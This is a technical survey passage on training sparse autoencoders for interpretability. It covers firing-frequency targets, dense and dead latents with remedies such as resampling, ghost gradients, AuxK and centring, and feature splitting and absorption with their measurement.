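Group Bias Adaptation used its default settings throughout, whereas the other methods each had several settings to choose from. Further runs on layer 26 showed that the defaults weren't critical. Results levelled off at about ten groups, and the lowest target mattered little if the highest was high enough. Setting the highest target to 5% increased the reconstruction error, and Chen and colleagues recommend setting it between 10% and 50%. A target of 50% barely limits the first group, since a latent with a bias of zero fires about half the time.

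These comparisons concern only reconstruction. Chen and colleagues also found that their method beat TopK on seed stability, but they left to future work any tests of whether the latents affect the model's behaviour.

### What the recovery theorem covers

Chen and colleagues proved that a simplified version of their algorithm recovers every feature, which they believe to be the first such guarantee for a method of training sparse autoencoders. The theorem assumes that each input is an exact sum of features and that

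- each input contains at most a small, fixed number of features, with no negative strengths;
- every feature is strong enough on a reasonable share of the inputs where it appears;
- no feature is much rarer than the most common one;
- any two features rarely occur together;
- the feature directions are random, with each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution.

The simplified algorithm has a single group of latents with one fixed bias, and a smooth function in place of the ReLU. Its output is scaled down so much that the latents don't affect one another's training. If there are enough latents and the bias is in the right range, with high probability every feature gets a latent pointing almost exactly in its direction after a small number of steps. The theorem guarantees this alignment, but not that the latent fires on the right inputs.

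With three equally strong features per input and a firing frequency of 1%, the formula in the proof gives about a million latents for each feature, because the proof relies on some latent starting out close to each feature by chance. But simulations needed at most about three latents per feature. In ordinary training, once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction error no longer contains it, so other latents move towards features that are still missing.

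The allowed range for the bias is more useful in practice. For a feature present on a share f of inputs, it corresponds to a ceiling on the latent's firing rate between f and roughly √f, though the upper limit is lower if the activations have few dimensions. A feature present on 0.01% of inputs could therefore suit a latent with a ceiling between 0.01% and 1%. This agrees with the second prediction, that a ceiling below a feature's true rate is harmful. It also suggests that a ceiling can be far above the true rate and still work.

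The condition on features occurring together is the most restrictive for language models. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given second feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. For 16,384 features, 1/√n is 0.8%. The theorem therefore excludes hierarchies such as dog and golden retriever, which lead to absorption. It also excludes common features, because a feature that is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, accompanies every other feature 5% of the time.

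The limit also appeared in simulations. With 256 features, where 1/√n is 6.25%, the share of features recovered fell sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached that value.

In another simulation, 4,096 features were equally common and three were active on each input. Group Bias Adaptation and TopK both recovered nearly all the features, and Group Bias Adaptation's average L0 settled near the correct value of 3. Chen and colleagues had set its highest targets between 0.01% and 0.1%, a range that includes the features' true frequency of 0.07% and is far below the default of 10%, though they describe the method as finding the correct L0 automatically.

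### Penalties on very frequent latents

Some researchers have tried to remove dense latents while leaving other frequencies free. At Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a term for the square of each latent's frequency to the L0 penalty, which by itself ignores how unevenly latents fire. The new penalty can be written as

> λ Σⱼ pⱼ(1 + pⱼ/p₀)

where pⱼ is the firing frequency of latent j in the batch. For latents that fire much less often than p₀, it is close to an ordinary L0 penalty. Well above p₀, it grows with the square of the frequency.

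With λ = 1 and p₀ = 10%, the always-on table gets a penalty of 11 and the diagonal table gets 3.5. The crowded table also gets 3.5, because the new term depends only on the columns.

The extra term also favours splitting. Suppose a feature is present on half of all inputs, and compare three ways of covering it without overlap:

| Latents | L0 penalty | Penalty with the squared term |
|---|---|---|
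| One, firing on 50% of inputs | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Five, each firing on 10% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Fifty, each firing on 1% | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Smith and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most of the dense latents without noticeably changing the rest of the frequency distribution. At equal L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder but still compared well with that of TopK and Gated autoencoders.

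Smith and colleagues measured interpretability by having a language model write an explanation of each latent and then predict the latent's activations from it. They weighted each latent's score by how often the latent fired. With an unweighted average, an autoencoder could score well by having many latents for particular word pairs, even if a few unreadable dense latents did most of the reconstruction. On the weighted measure, the new penalty left interpretability unchanged or slightly improved it.

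A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), which presents the same method, asked in the comments how anyone knew that the dense latents weren't real. They might be directions in a part of the activation space that the model uses all the time. Splitting them into rarer latents could then raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. The developers replied that this was plausible, and that they had shared the penalty as a proof of concept without claiming it was better than standard training. Google nevertheless used a penalty of this kind in Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

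### What dense latents represent

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests the reader's suggestion. The researchers took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Both results held for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and training the original autoencoder for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

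So something in the activations causes dense latents to form. The experiment doesn't show that each dense latent is a single feature, because a region crowded with sparse features might also produce one. The researchers suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Each pair can represent one quantity that may be positive or negative. If the quantity is nearly always present, each latent may fire on up to half of all inputs. The two position-related latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small may be such a pair.

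The clearest cases in Gemma 2 2B have an identifiable job:

- Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
- In the last layers, some raise or lower the probability of all words that begin with a certain letter. At layer 25, 20% of dense latents were of this type.
- One pair at layer 25 follows how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing its direction made the model's predictions more certain, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the normalisation step through which it was thought to act.

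Another type of latent has no fixed meaning. One pair of opposite latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's activations along such directions and asked a second language model to judge which of the two latents the resulting text matched. For the pairs that responded best, 2–5% of the judge's answers were "unclear" when it was given examples from the same context, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other contexts. If these directions represent whatever topic is current, no single label can describe them, and a low interpretability score doesn't mean that the latent is a mistake.

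The researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They also warn that dense latents may span the right part of the space without individually pointing in the right directions. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), gives some support to this, since training from another random seed recovered the space that dense latents span but not the individual latents. Dense latents may therefore capture a real signal and still fail the test of direction match.

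A frequency penalty doesn't solve that problem. Some features, like position in the sentence, are relevant to nearly every token. If the model uses each side of such a signal on half of all inputs, a 10% ceiling would spread that side over at least five latents. The penalty is easier to defend for dense latents that are mixtures of sparse features, but firing frequency alone isn't enough to distinguish them from latents that represent a dense feature.

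### One target or several

The fourth prediction was that a single frequency target would distort features whose true rates differ. Signals such as sentence position make these rates vary widely in a language model, and the experiments on real models were consistent with the prediction. Zipf quotas beat uniform quotas in Ayonrinde's tests, and ten ceilings beat one in all of Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen. The second comparison is stronger because Chen and colleagues trained the single-target version from the start and tried four different targets. But both comparisons measured reconstruction or the model's loss, not faithfulness.

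Chen and colleagues tested recovery directly on synthetic data with 384 features in 100 dimensions. Each input contained three features, and half the features were rarer than the others. One version of the algorithm had a single ceiling of 1%, and the other had four groups with ceilings of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The single-ceiling version recovered far fewer features once the rare ones were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. The grouped version also had trouble with rare features, but it still recovered a good portion of them when they were less than a tenth as frequent as the common ones.

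In a companion experiment, half of the features differed from the rest in strength instead of frequency, and grouping gave no clear advantage. This helps to rule out the explanation that groups help simply by making the latents more varied, because then they might have helped in this experiment too.

The single ceiling could have failed for two reasons. When the rare features are a tenth as frequent as the common ones, they appear on about 0.14% of inputs and the common ones on about 1.4%. The ceiling lets a latent fire on up to 1% of inputs, so most of the training for a latent that has begun to learn a rare feature could come from inputs without that feature. A common feature appears too often for one latent to cover under the ceiling, so it may occupy several, as the second prediction implies. The experiment counted only how many features had a matching latent, so it can't show which of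 these happened.

The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues showed that row rules also have trouble with unequal frequencies. Some of the loss of rare features under a single ceiling may therefore come from this general difficulty rather than from the ceiling itself.

The prediction therefore holds in general, but its details remain untested. Latents for rare features should fire falsely only under a quota such as uniform Feature Choice, which forces every latent to use its full share of the batch. Under a ceiling, a latent for a rare feature can fire as rarely as the feature appears. Ceilings are therefore safer when the true frequencies are unknown, as long as some ceilings are high enough for the most common features.

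## Dead latents

A dead latent takes up a place in the dictionary but adds nothing to any reconstruction. This leaves fewer directions for the model's features, though the dead latent itself doesn't misrepresent the model. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives the example of a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% dead, which can represent at most 9,600 concepts. The surviving latents may then have to mix several features, which is the problem sparse autoencoders are supposed to solve.

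### How a latent dies

A latent dies if its reading is negative on every input, because a ReLU then always outputs zero. Under a top-k rule, a latent with positive readings can also die if they are never among the k largest. A JumpReLU latent dies if its reading never passes its threshold.

In all these cases, the latent's encoder and decoder get no gradient, because an input only updates the latents that are active on it. A dead latent can therefore recover only if something else changes. A latent with positive readings may reach the top k if other latents shrink. A latent with negative readings can recover only if the baseline c changes, which is possible because c is also part of the reconstruction and so still gets a gradient.

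The optimizer can worsen the problem. Adam, the usual version of gradient descent, keeps running averages of past gradients, which become outdated while a latent is inactive. If the latent then fires briefly, it can get such a large update that it stops firing again.

### How many inputs to check

Every count of dead latents depends on the sample size. Gao and colleagues called a latent dead if it hadn't fired for 10 million tokens, while Simon and colleagues used 100,000 held-out inputs.

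If a latent fires on a share p of inputs, independently each time, the probability that it stays silent on N inputs is

> (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, an autoencoder had 2 million latents and k = 32, so the average latent would fire about once in 62,500 tokens. Such a latent would have about a 20% chance of being wrongly classified as dead in a sample of 100,000 tokens, and almost no chance in a sample of 10 million. Simon and colleagues could use a smaller sample because they had only 8,192 latents with k = 64, so the average latent would fire once in 128 inputs. They checked that their counts levelled off at around 100,000 inputs.

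Even 10 million tokens can be too few to distinguish a dead latent from one that tracks a very rare feature. A latent that correctly fires once per 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size.

### Published rates

The best-known high rate of dead latents comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024), which trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Later figures come from a wider range of models, including the protein model ESM3 and the image model DINOv2-L.

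| Study | Model | Latents | Method | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | L1 | About 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 2 million | TopK, no remedies | Up to 90% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | TopK, with remedies | 7% |
| Ayonrinde | GPT-2 small | About 6,000 | L1 | 9% |
| Ayonrinde | GPT-2 small | About 6,000 | TopK | 0% |
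| Simon and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 8,192 | TopK | Near 0% |
| Simon and colleagues | ESM3 | 8,192 | TopK, no remedies | About 75% |
| Simon and colleagues | DINOv2-L | 8,192 | JumpReLU | 63% |

Two of these figures often appear in a misleading form. Ayonrinde gives the rate for Claude 3 Sonnet as 64.7%, but Gao and colleagues say that 12 million of the same autoencoder's 34 million latents were alive. The extra decimal place seems to come from dividing these rounded numbers. Ayonrinde also lists the 90% as a result for 16 million latents, but it comes from the GPT-2 small experiment with 2 million. The drop from 90% to 7% therefore compares different autoencoders.

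Wider dictionaries tend to have more dead latents. In January 2024, Anthropic reported that more than half the latents in very large autoencoders could easily be dead. That April, a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported fewer than 1% dead with an improved L1 recipe and no special remedies. Yet about two-thirds of the latents in the 34-million-latent autoencoder were dead, so a low rate at one width doesn't guarantee a low rate at a much larger one.

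With a lower k, dead latents also take longer to revive. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained TopK autoencoders on GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, varying k from 16 to 256 and the width from 2,048 to 16,384. The sparser autoencoders took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially at larger widths, and some never revived them all. This makes sense because a lower k or a wider dictionary gives the average latent fewer inputs to learn from.

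### Resampling, ghost gradients and auxiliary losses

Resampling, the earliest of the standard remedies for language models, replaces dead latents during training:

1. At set points, find the latents that have been silent for a long time.
2. Find directions in which the reconstruction error is large.
3. Restart the dead latents with weights that point towards those directions.

Gao and colleagues resampled four times in each training run of their ReLU, Gated and ProLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small.

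Anthropic's ghost gradients instead give dead latents a training signal at every step:

1. Compute the residual, x − x̂, which is the part of the activation that the live latents miss.
2. Run the autoencoder again using only latents that have been silent for 2 million tokens, with the exponential eᵘ in place of the ReLU, where u is the latent's reading.
3. Scale the output to half the length of the residual.
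4. Measure the squared distance between this output and the residual.
5. Scale that distance to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total loss.

The exponential and its slope are positive even when a latent's reading is negative, so the latent can learn. Because the output is shorter than the residual, training tends to raise the readings until the latents become active again. The gradient calculation treats the scaling factors as constants.

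Ghost gradients often left no dead latents but roughly doubled the computation. In a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's team reported that they helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. The team also found a bug in its implementation that had been improving the results, and said it didn't understand well why or when the method helped.

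Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, AuxK, is a cheaper version of the same idea:

1. Find the latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens.
2. On each input, take the largest readings among them, typically 512, and decode them into a vector ê.
3. Add ‖(x − x̂) − ê‖²/32 to the loss.

AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation because it reuses readings the encoder has already computed. Gao and colleagues combined it with a second remedy, starting each latent's encoder pattern in the same direction as its decoder. With either remedy or both, the number of dead latents generally fell during training after an early spike.

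AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so those with negative readings still get no gradient. Ghost gradients reach them, but weakly, because the gradient scales with the exponential of the reading, which is only about 0.00005 for a reading of −10. Simon and colleagues suspect this is why ghost gradients fail when readings are far below zero.

Anthropic's 2025 recipe tries to prevent dead latents from the start. Besides a small penalty on latents that don't fire, it sets each latent's initial offset so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of latents. With 131,072 latents, that is about 7.6% of inputs. This initialization is in effect a frequency target that applies only before training begins. The sparsity penalty then grows slowly from zero. The team considered the initialization important for avoiding dead latents, though it hadn't extensively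 tested the separate parts of the recipe.

### Activation outliers

These remedies mostly treat dead latents as a problem with training. Simon and colleagues found that in some models, most latents are dead before training starts. With all offsets and the baseline at zero, a latent with encoder pattern w has the reading

> w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where μ is the mean activation. The first term is the same on every input. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate gets a constant +10, which swamps the rest, and it fires on every input. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets a constant −10 and never fires.

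The severity of the problem depends on the ratio

> γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. With random encoder patterns, the share of latents that have negative readings on all N inputs is approximately

> Φ(−C/γ)

Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. For TopK, the share of latents that never reach the top k is approximately

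> Φ(t − C/γ)

where t depends on k and the width, and is 2.42 for k = 64 and 8,192 latents. These formulas give the following rates at the start of training:

| γ | Readings always negative | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |
| No limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes latents whose readings are always negative. TopK therefore starts with many more dead latents than a plain ReLU, though the large mean comes from the model being studied.

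Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 layers of language, image, protein and genome models. The ratio γ predicted the ranking of layers by dead latents well, with correlations of 0.82 for always-negative readings and 0.89 for TopK. On synthetic data, they raised γ either by increasing the mean or by reducing the variation around it, and both changes produced more dead latents. This is good evidence that the ratio itself causes latents to die.

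Further synthetic experiments show why training often doesn't revive dead latents. With γ = 20, latents that had positive readings but never reached the top k revived within about 200,000 steps, as the live latents shrank. Latents with negative readings took far longer because the baseline had to learn the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze the baseline, these latents never revived. With γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

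The baseline learns slowly for two reasons. A large input magnifies the effect of a small change in an encoder weight but not of a change in the baseline, so latents learn to represent the mean first. Once they do, the reconstruction error produces little gradient on the baseline. AuxK helps mainly by preventing latents from falling below zero while others are reviving, and doesn't make the baseline learn faster.

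Starting the baseline at the centre of the activations fixes dead latents, because it removes the constant term from every reading. In the middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead by the end of training without a remedy, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centring.

A few extreme tokens can distort the mean, so it isn't always a safe choice of centre. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, centring on the mean raised the initial share of dead latents from 55% to 89%. Centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activations, reduced the share to zero.

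Centring also improved the latents that survived. On synthetic data with γ = 40, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest decoder direction rose from 0.38 to 0.97. On ESM3, a centred autoencoder with 2,048 latents matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents matched 73. A concept counted as matched if a probe using one latent detected it with an F1 score above 0.7.

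In an autoencoder trained on Evo1, a genome model, centring the activations still left 73% of latents dead at the start of training and about 58% dead at the end. Four of the 4,096 directions carried 99% of the variance in Evo1's activations, so only latents aligned with those directions could reach the top k. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction left no latents dead at the start, but it changes which errors the autoencoder's loss penalizes most.

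Outliers affect ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, so they can cause dead latents whichever of these sparsity rules is used. They probably don't explain the 90% rate on GPT-2 small, because Gao and colleagues already started their baseline at the geometric median and GPT-2 has a low γ. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried, but their dictionaries had only 8,192 latents, so we can't tell from these results whether centring is enough for dictionaries with millions.

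Too much sparsity pressure can also kill latents even when there are no outliers. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, a centred ReLU autoencoder started with no dead latents but ended with about 80% dead under a heavy L1 penalty. Lowering k during training can also kill latents, although Makhzani and Frey used such a schedule to prevent dead units.

### The reported 0% for Feature Choice

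Ayonrinde reports that Feature Choice, which gives each latent a quota of firings in every batch, leaves no latents dead at widths of about 6,000, 16 million and 34 million. The quota addresses both ways a latent can die. Each latent fires on the inputs where its own readings are highest, even if other latents have higher readings there. As defined, the rule keeps those readings even if they are negative, so the latent still gets a gradient.

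The result at 6,000 latents is plausible but is weak evidence about the quota's effect, because TopK also had 0% dead latents at that width. Feature Choice was used only in the fine-tuning stage, and the first stage used both AuxK and the extra loss for latents that fired too little. Those losses could have removed the dead latents before Feature Choice began.

The figures for 16 and 34 million latents are harder to accept. Ayonrinde describes experiments on GPT-2 small with 3,072 to 24,576 latents, which is 4 to 32 times the model's activation size of 768. The appendices mention two further losses for the "largest runs", but describe no run with millions of latents. At that activation size, an autoencoder with 34 million latents would need about 52 billion encoder and decoder weights.

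The quota is also impractical at those widths with a batch size of 1,536. If each of 16 million latents fires once per batch, the average L0 is more than 10,000. An average L0 of 64 would require at least 250,000 inputs per batch with uniform quotas, and more than 3.5 million with Ayonrinde's Zipf-shaped quotas. In a smaller batch, the algorithm rounds the quotas of the rarest latents down to zero, so they don't have to fire. According to a footnote in the paper, batches need only be large enough for each latent to fire every few batches.

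The evidence therefore supports a rate of 0% dead latents at a few thousand latents, after training with auxiliary losses. The 0% at 16 and 34 million latents could follow from how the rule is defined if the batches were large enough, but the paper gives no experiment to support it.

### What a minimum firing frequency guarantees

The first prediction was that row rules allow both dead and dense latents, while a floor on firing frequency prevents dead ones. Row rules clearly allow both. In MacMillan and Ouellette's early tests with an L1 penalty, a small set of latents fired on every input and much of the dictionary went unused. Simon and colleagues also found that latents split into always-on and never-on groups when the mean activation was large.

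But row rules don't make dead latents inevitable. Good initialisation and auxiliary losses kept the share of dead latents at 7% in a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents, and Anthropic's L1 recipe kept it below 1% in narrower autoencoders. The choice of row rule seems to matter less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the alternatives to TopK had similar or lower rates, though the GPT-2 versions also used resampling.

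If every quota is at least one, the claim about floors holds by construction, but only for training batches. Ayonrinde suggests replacing the quota with a fixed cutoff when processing single tokens, and a latent may never pass that cutoff on new text. Measuring how much the floor helps would require training Feature Choice from the start, without auxiliary losses, and comparing it with TopK trained the same way.

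Group Bias Adaptation may not revive every dead latent. It raises the offset of a latent that has stopped firing, but never above zero. A latent whose readings are negative even with an offset of zero would stay dead unless its readings changed for some other reason.

Firing also doesn't show that a latent represents anything. Under Feature Choice, even a latent with a random direction would fire on the inputs that matched it best. It would at least receive gradients, so it could learn a real feature, but the quota itself doesn't favour real features over noise. Ayonrinde suspected that many latents revived by earlier methods were still not very useful, but the results for Feature Choice cover only the model's loss and the number of dead latents.

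An autoencoder can have fewer dead latents and still give worse results. In Simon and colleagues' tests on ESM3, normalising each activation reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to 20%, but the autoencoder matched fewer biological concepts than one trained without this normalisation.

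## Feature splitting and feature absorption

A latent can fire regularly and still misrepresent the model. Splitting leaves it covering only part of a feature, while absorption makes it miss some occurrences of a general concept it appears to detect. Counting dead latents doesn't reveal either defect, and neither necessarily harms reconstruction, so researchers have built separate tests for them.

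### Detecting splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023. One of their smaller dictionaries had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for passages that encode ordinary text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simpler case in Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. In one of these autoencoders, two latents detected tokens that start with the letter L, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. To count such splits, they trained probes (simple linear classifiers) on a growing number of latents:

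1. Find the latents that best predict a labelled concept, such as "starts with L".
2. Train a probe on the best latent alone, then on the best two, and so on.
3. If an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, count it as part of a split.

Adding the second latent raised the score sharply for L but barely changed it for N. Splits were more common in autoencoders with a lower L0.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared autoencoders of different sizes by inserting latents from a larger one into a smaller one. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They called a latent novel if inserting it improved the reconstruction, since this meant it carried information the smaller autoencoder lacked. A worse reconstruction meant that the smaller autoencoder already had the information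 and was now adding it twice.

Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by decoder direction. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

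The other latents resembled ones that the smaller dictionary already had. Leask and colleagues swapped them in as groups, in place of their counterparts. On average, each swap improved the reconstruction and lowered L0. This kind of splitting therefore makes the code sparser, so a rule that limits activity on each input can encourage it.

### Finer features or a fault

Chanin and colleagues don't regard every split as a problem. The two L latents are both easy to identify, and for some purposes a pair is more useful than a single latent. The model may well represent capital and lowercase letters separately, in which case the larger dictionary is more faithful. Novel latents also show that a small dictionary can miss features altogether.

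Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *C2R*. If "mathematics" splits into "algebra", "geometry" and so on, the dictionary no longer shows the general concept that the model uses. It also uses latents that could have represented something new for variations of a known concept.

Leask and colleagues add that some narrow latents may be combinations that the model doesn't represent as units. Suppose the model has three colour features and three shape features. A dictionary with six latents, one for each feature, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, is sparser because it needs only one, but it has no latent for "blue".

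To look for latents that combine several features, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It represented the direction for "Einstein" as a combination of latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

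This shows that many narrow latents have internal structure, but not that they are mistakes. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A model could also have a genuine "Einstein" feature whose direction happens to overlap with "scientist".

The two views are compatible if the autoencoder keeps the general latent. If a model represents both "dog" and "golden retriever", the autoencoder needs a latent for each, so learning the narrow latents is correct and losing the general one is an error. Testing whether the model uses the general feature requires intervening on the model, because probe scores and cosine similarities can't show this. The clearest example of this comes from absorption.

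### The latent for "starts with S"

In an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 of one Gemma Scope autoencoder seems to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on the token "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe trained on the model's activations identifies its first letter. Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" and its variants.

Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe direction, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the tokens it detects, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

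Chanin and colleagues tested whether this contribution affects the model's output. They asked Gemma for the first letter of "short" and removed one latent at a time. Removing latent 1085 hurt the answer far more than removing any other. When they first took the S direction out of latent 1085, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. Latent 1085, the "short" latent, was therefore supplying the information that "short" starts with S.

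Someone looking only at the tokens on which latent 6510 fires would not notice the tokens on which it should fire but doesn't. This is a problem for any use that depends on recall, such as monitoring a model for deception or bias.

### What each code costs

Chanin and colleagues used a toy model with four orthogonal features to trace absorption to feature hierarchies. One feature (the parent) was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an L1 autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rarer features (the child) could occur only with the parent, the autoencoder learned an absorbed code for that pair but still recovered the other two features perfectly.

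The costs are easy to work out for the parent and child. Let f and g be their directions, both of length 1, and let both features have strength 1 when present. On an input with both, the activation is f + g. Absorption by a fraction α gives the child latent the direction αf + g, scaled to length 1. The latents then need the following strengths for perfect reconstruction:

> parent latent: 1 − α
>
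> child latent: √(1 + α²)

With α = 0 the code is faithful. With α = 1 the parent latent is silent whenever the child is present.

| | Faithful (α = 0) | Partly absorbed (α = 1/3) | Fully absorbed (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent fires on | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Child latent fires on | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average L0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average L1 | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.271 |
| Sum of column norms | 0.724 | 0.707 | 0.763 |
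| Cosine between the two latents | 0 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

All three codes reconstruct every input perfectly, so the choice between them depends only on the sparsity rule. L1 falls steadily as absorption increases, but L0 falls only when absorption is complete, because both latents fire until then.

Chanin and colleagues proved the L1 result in general for one parent and one child. In their version, the fully absorbed code has an L1 of 0.25, because the child latent's decoder direction can grow longer than 1 without penalty. If all directions have length 1, absorption still lowers the L1, but by less.

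A column norm is the square root of a latent's mean squared activation over all inputs. The norms are √0.25 and √0.05 in the faithful code, and √0.20 and √0.10 in the fully absorbed code. The squared norms add up to 0.30 in both codes, but the norms themselves have a smaller sum when the split is more uneven. A penalty on column norms is therefore lower for the faithful code than for the fully absorbed one, the opposite of L0 and L1. It is even lower for the partly absorbed code.

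Absorption can also turn into splitting. Suppose five children, each present on 5% of inputs and never two together, cover all the parent's occurrences. If all five absorb the parent, the parent latent never fires, and five narrow latents replace it. This lowers L0 from 0.50 to 0.25. It also slightly lowers the sum of column norms, from 1.618 to 1.581, so a plain column-norm penalty doesn't prevent this.

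In pure splitting, several latents share the same direction but fire on different inputs. This leaves L0 and L1 unchanged but raises the sum of column norms. For a feature present on 20% of inputs, the sum is 0.447 with one latent, 0.632 with two and 0.894 with four. Four is the fewest latents that could cover the feature if each may fire on at most 5% of inputs.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) proved in *Priors in Time* that a tight limit on how many latents may fire for each input can force a kind of splitting. If activations near some point vary in m independent ways, and an autoencoder can use at most m latents per input, it can keep its error low only by using different latents for some neighbouring inputs. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle and only one latent may fire at a time, each latent has to cover an arc, because no single direction fits the whole circle.

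### How far the cost argument reaches

Training may not find the code with the lower loss. In Plascencia's 200 training runs, theory predicted that some latents would merge a parent and child into a joint direction, but none did. Those autoencoders had far too many active latents, so the pressure towards sparsity may have been too weak to cause merging.

Two further results from Chanin and colleagues' toy model show that absorption is often partial. When the parent's strength varied, its latent still fired on inputs with the child, but at about 0.22 instead of 1, and it did not fire at all when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. The weak firing corrects for the fixed mixture of parent and child in the child latent. When the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. Some absorption can therefore occur without a strict hierarchy.

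Co-occurrence also seems to matter in real models. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes a training method that disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the text. The method consistently reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a different failure, in which the dictionary keeps the parent and loses the children. Suppose k children of one parent are active, and each differs from the parent's direction by an amount s. Using only the parent latent saves k − 1 active latents but adds ks² to the squared error. With a penalty of λ per active latent, this is worthwhile when

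> λ > s²k/(k − 1)

For two children with s = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Heavy penalties can therefore remove the specific latents as well as the general ones.

### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues' absorption rate follows the steps of the "short" example. They first use probes to find the main latents for each letter, including any split latents. They then look for tokens on which all the main latents are inactive but a probe on the model's activations still detects the letter. For these tokens, they estimate how much each remaining latent contributes to the model's spelling. A token counts as absorption if one latent contributes far more than any other and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The rate is the number of tokens that count as absorption divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

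The rate is deliberately conservative. It misses partial absorption, because the main latents still fire, and it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also can't cover layers after 17 in Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it answers.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adapted the measure for a suite of eight tests that has become the standard one in the field. A latent's contribution is its activation multiplied by the part of its decoder direction that lies along the probe direction. If the main latents contribute less than the activation contains, the score for that token is

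> absorption = contribution of other latents / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

The final score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. In the parent and child example, the fully absorbed code scores 1 on inputs with the child. These inputs are a fifth of the parent's occurrences, so the code averages 0.20. The partly absorbed code averages 0.067. Chanin and colleagues' rate would be at most 20% for the fully absorbed code and zero for the partly absorbed one.

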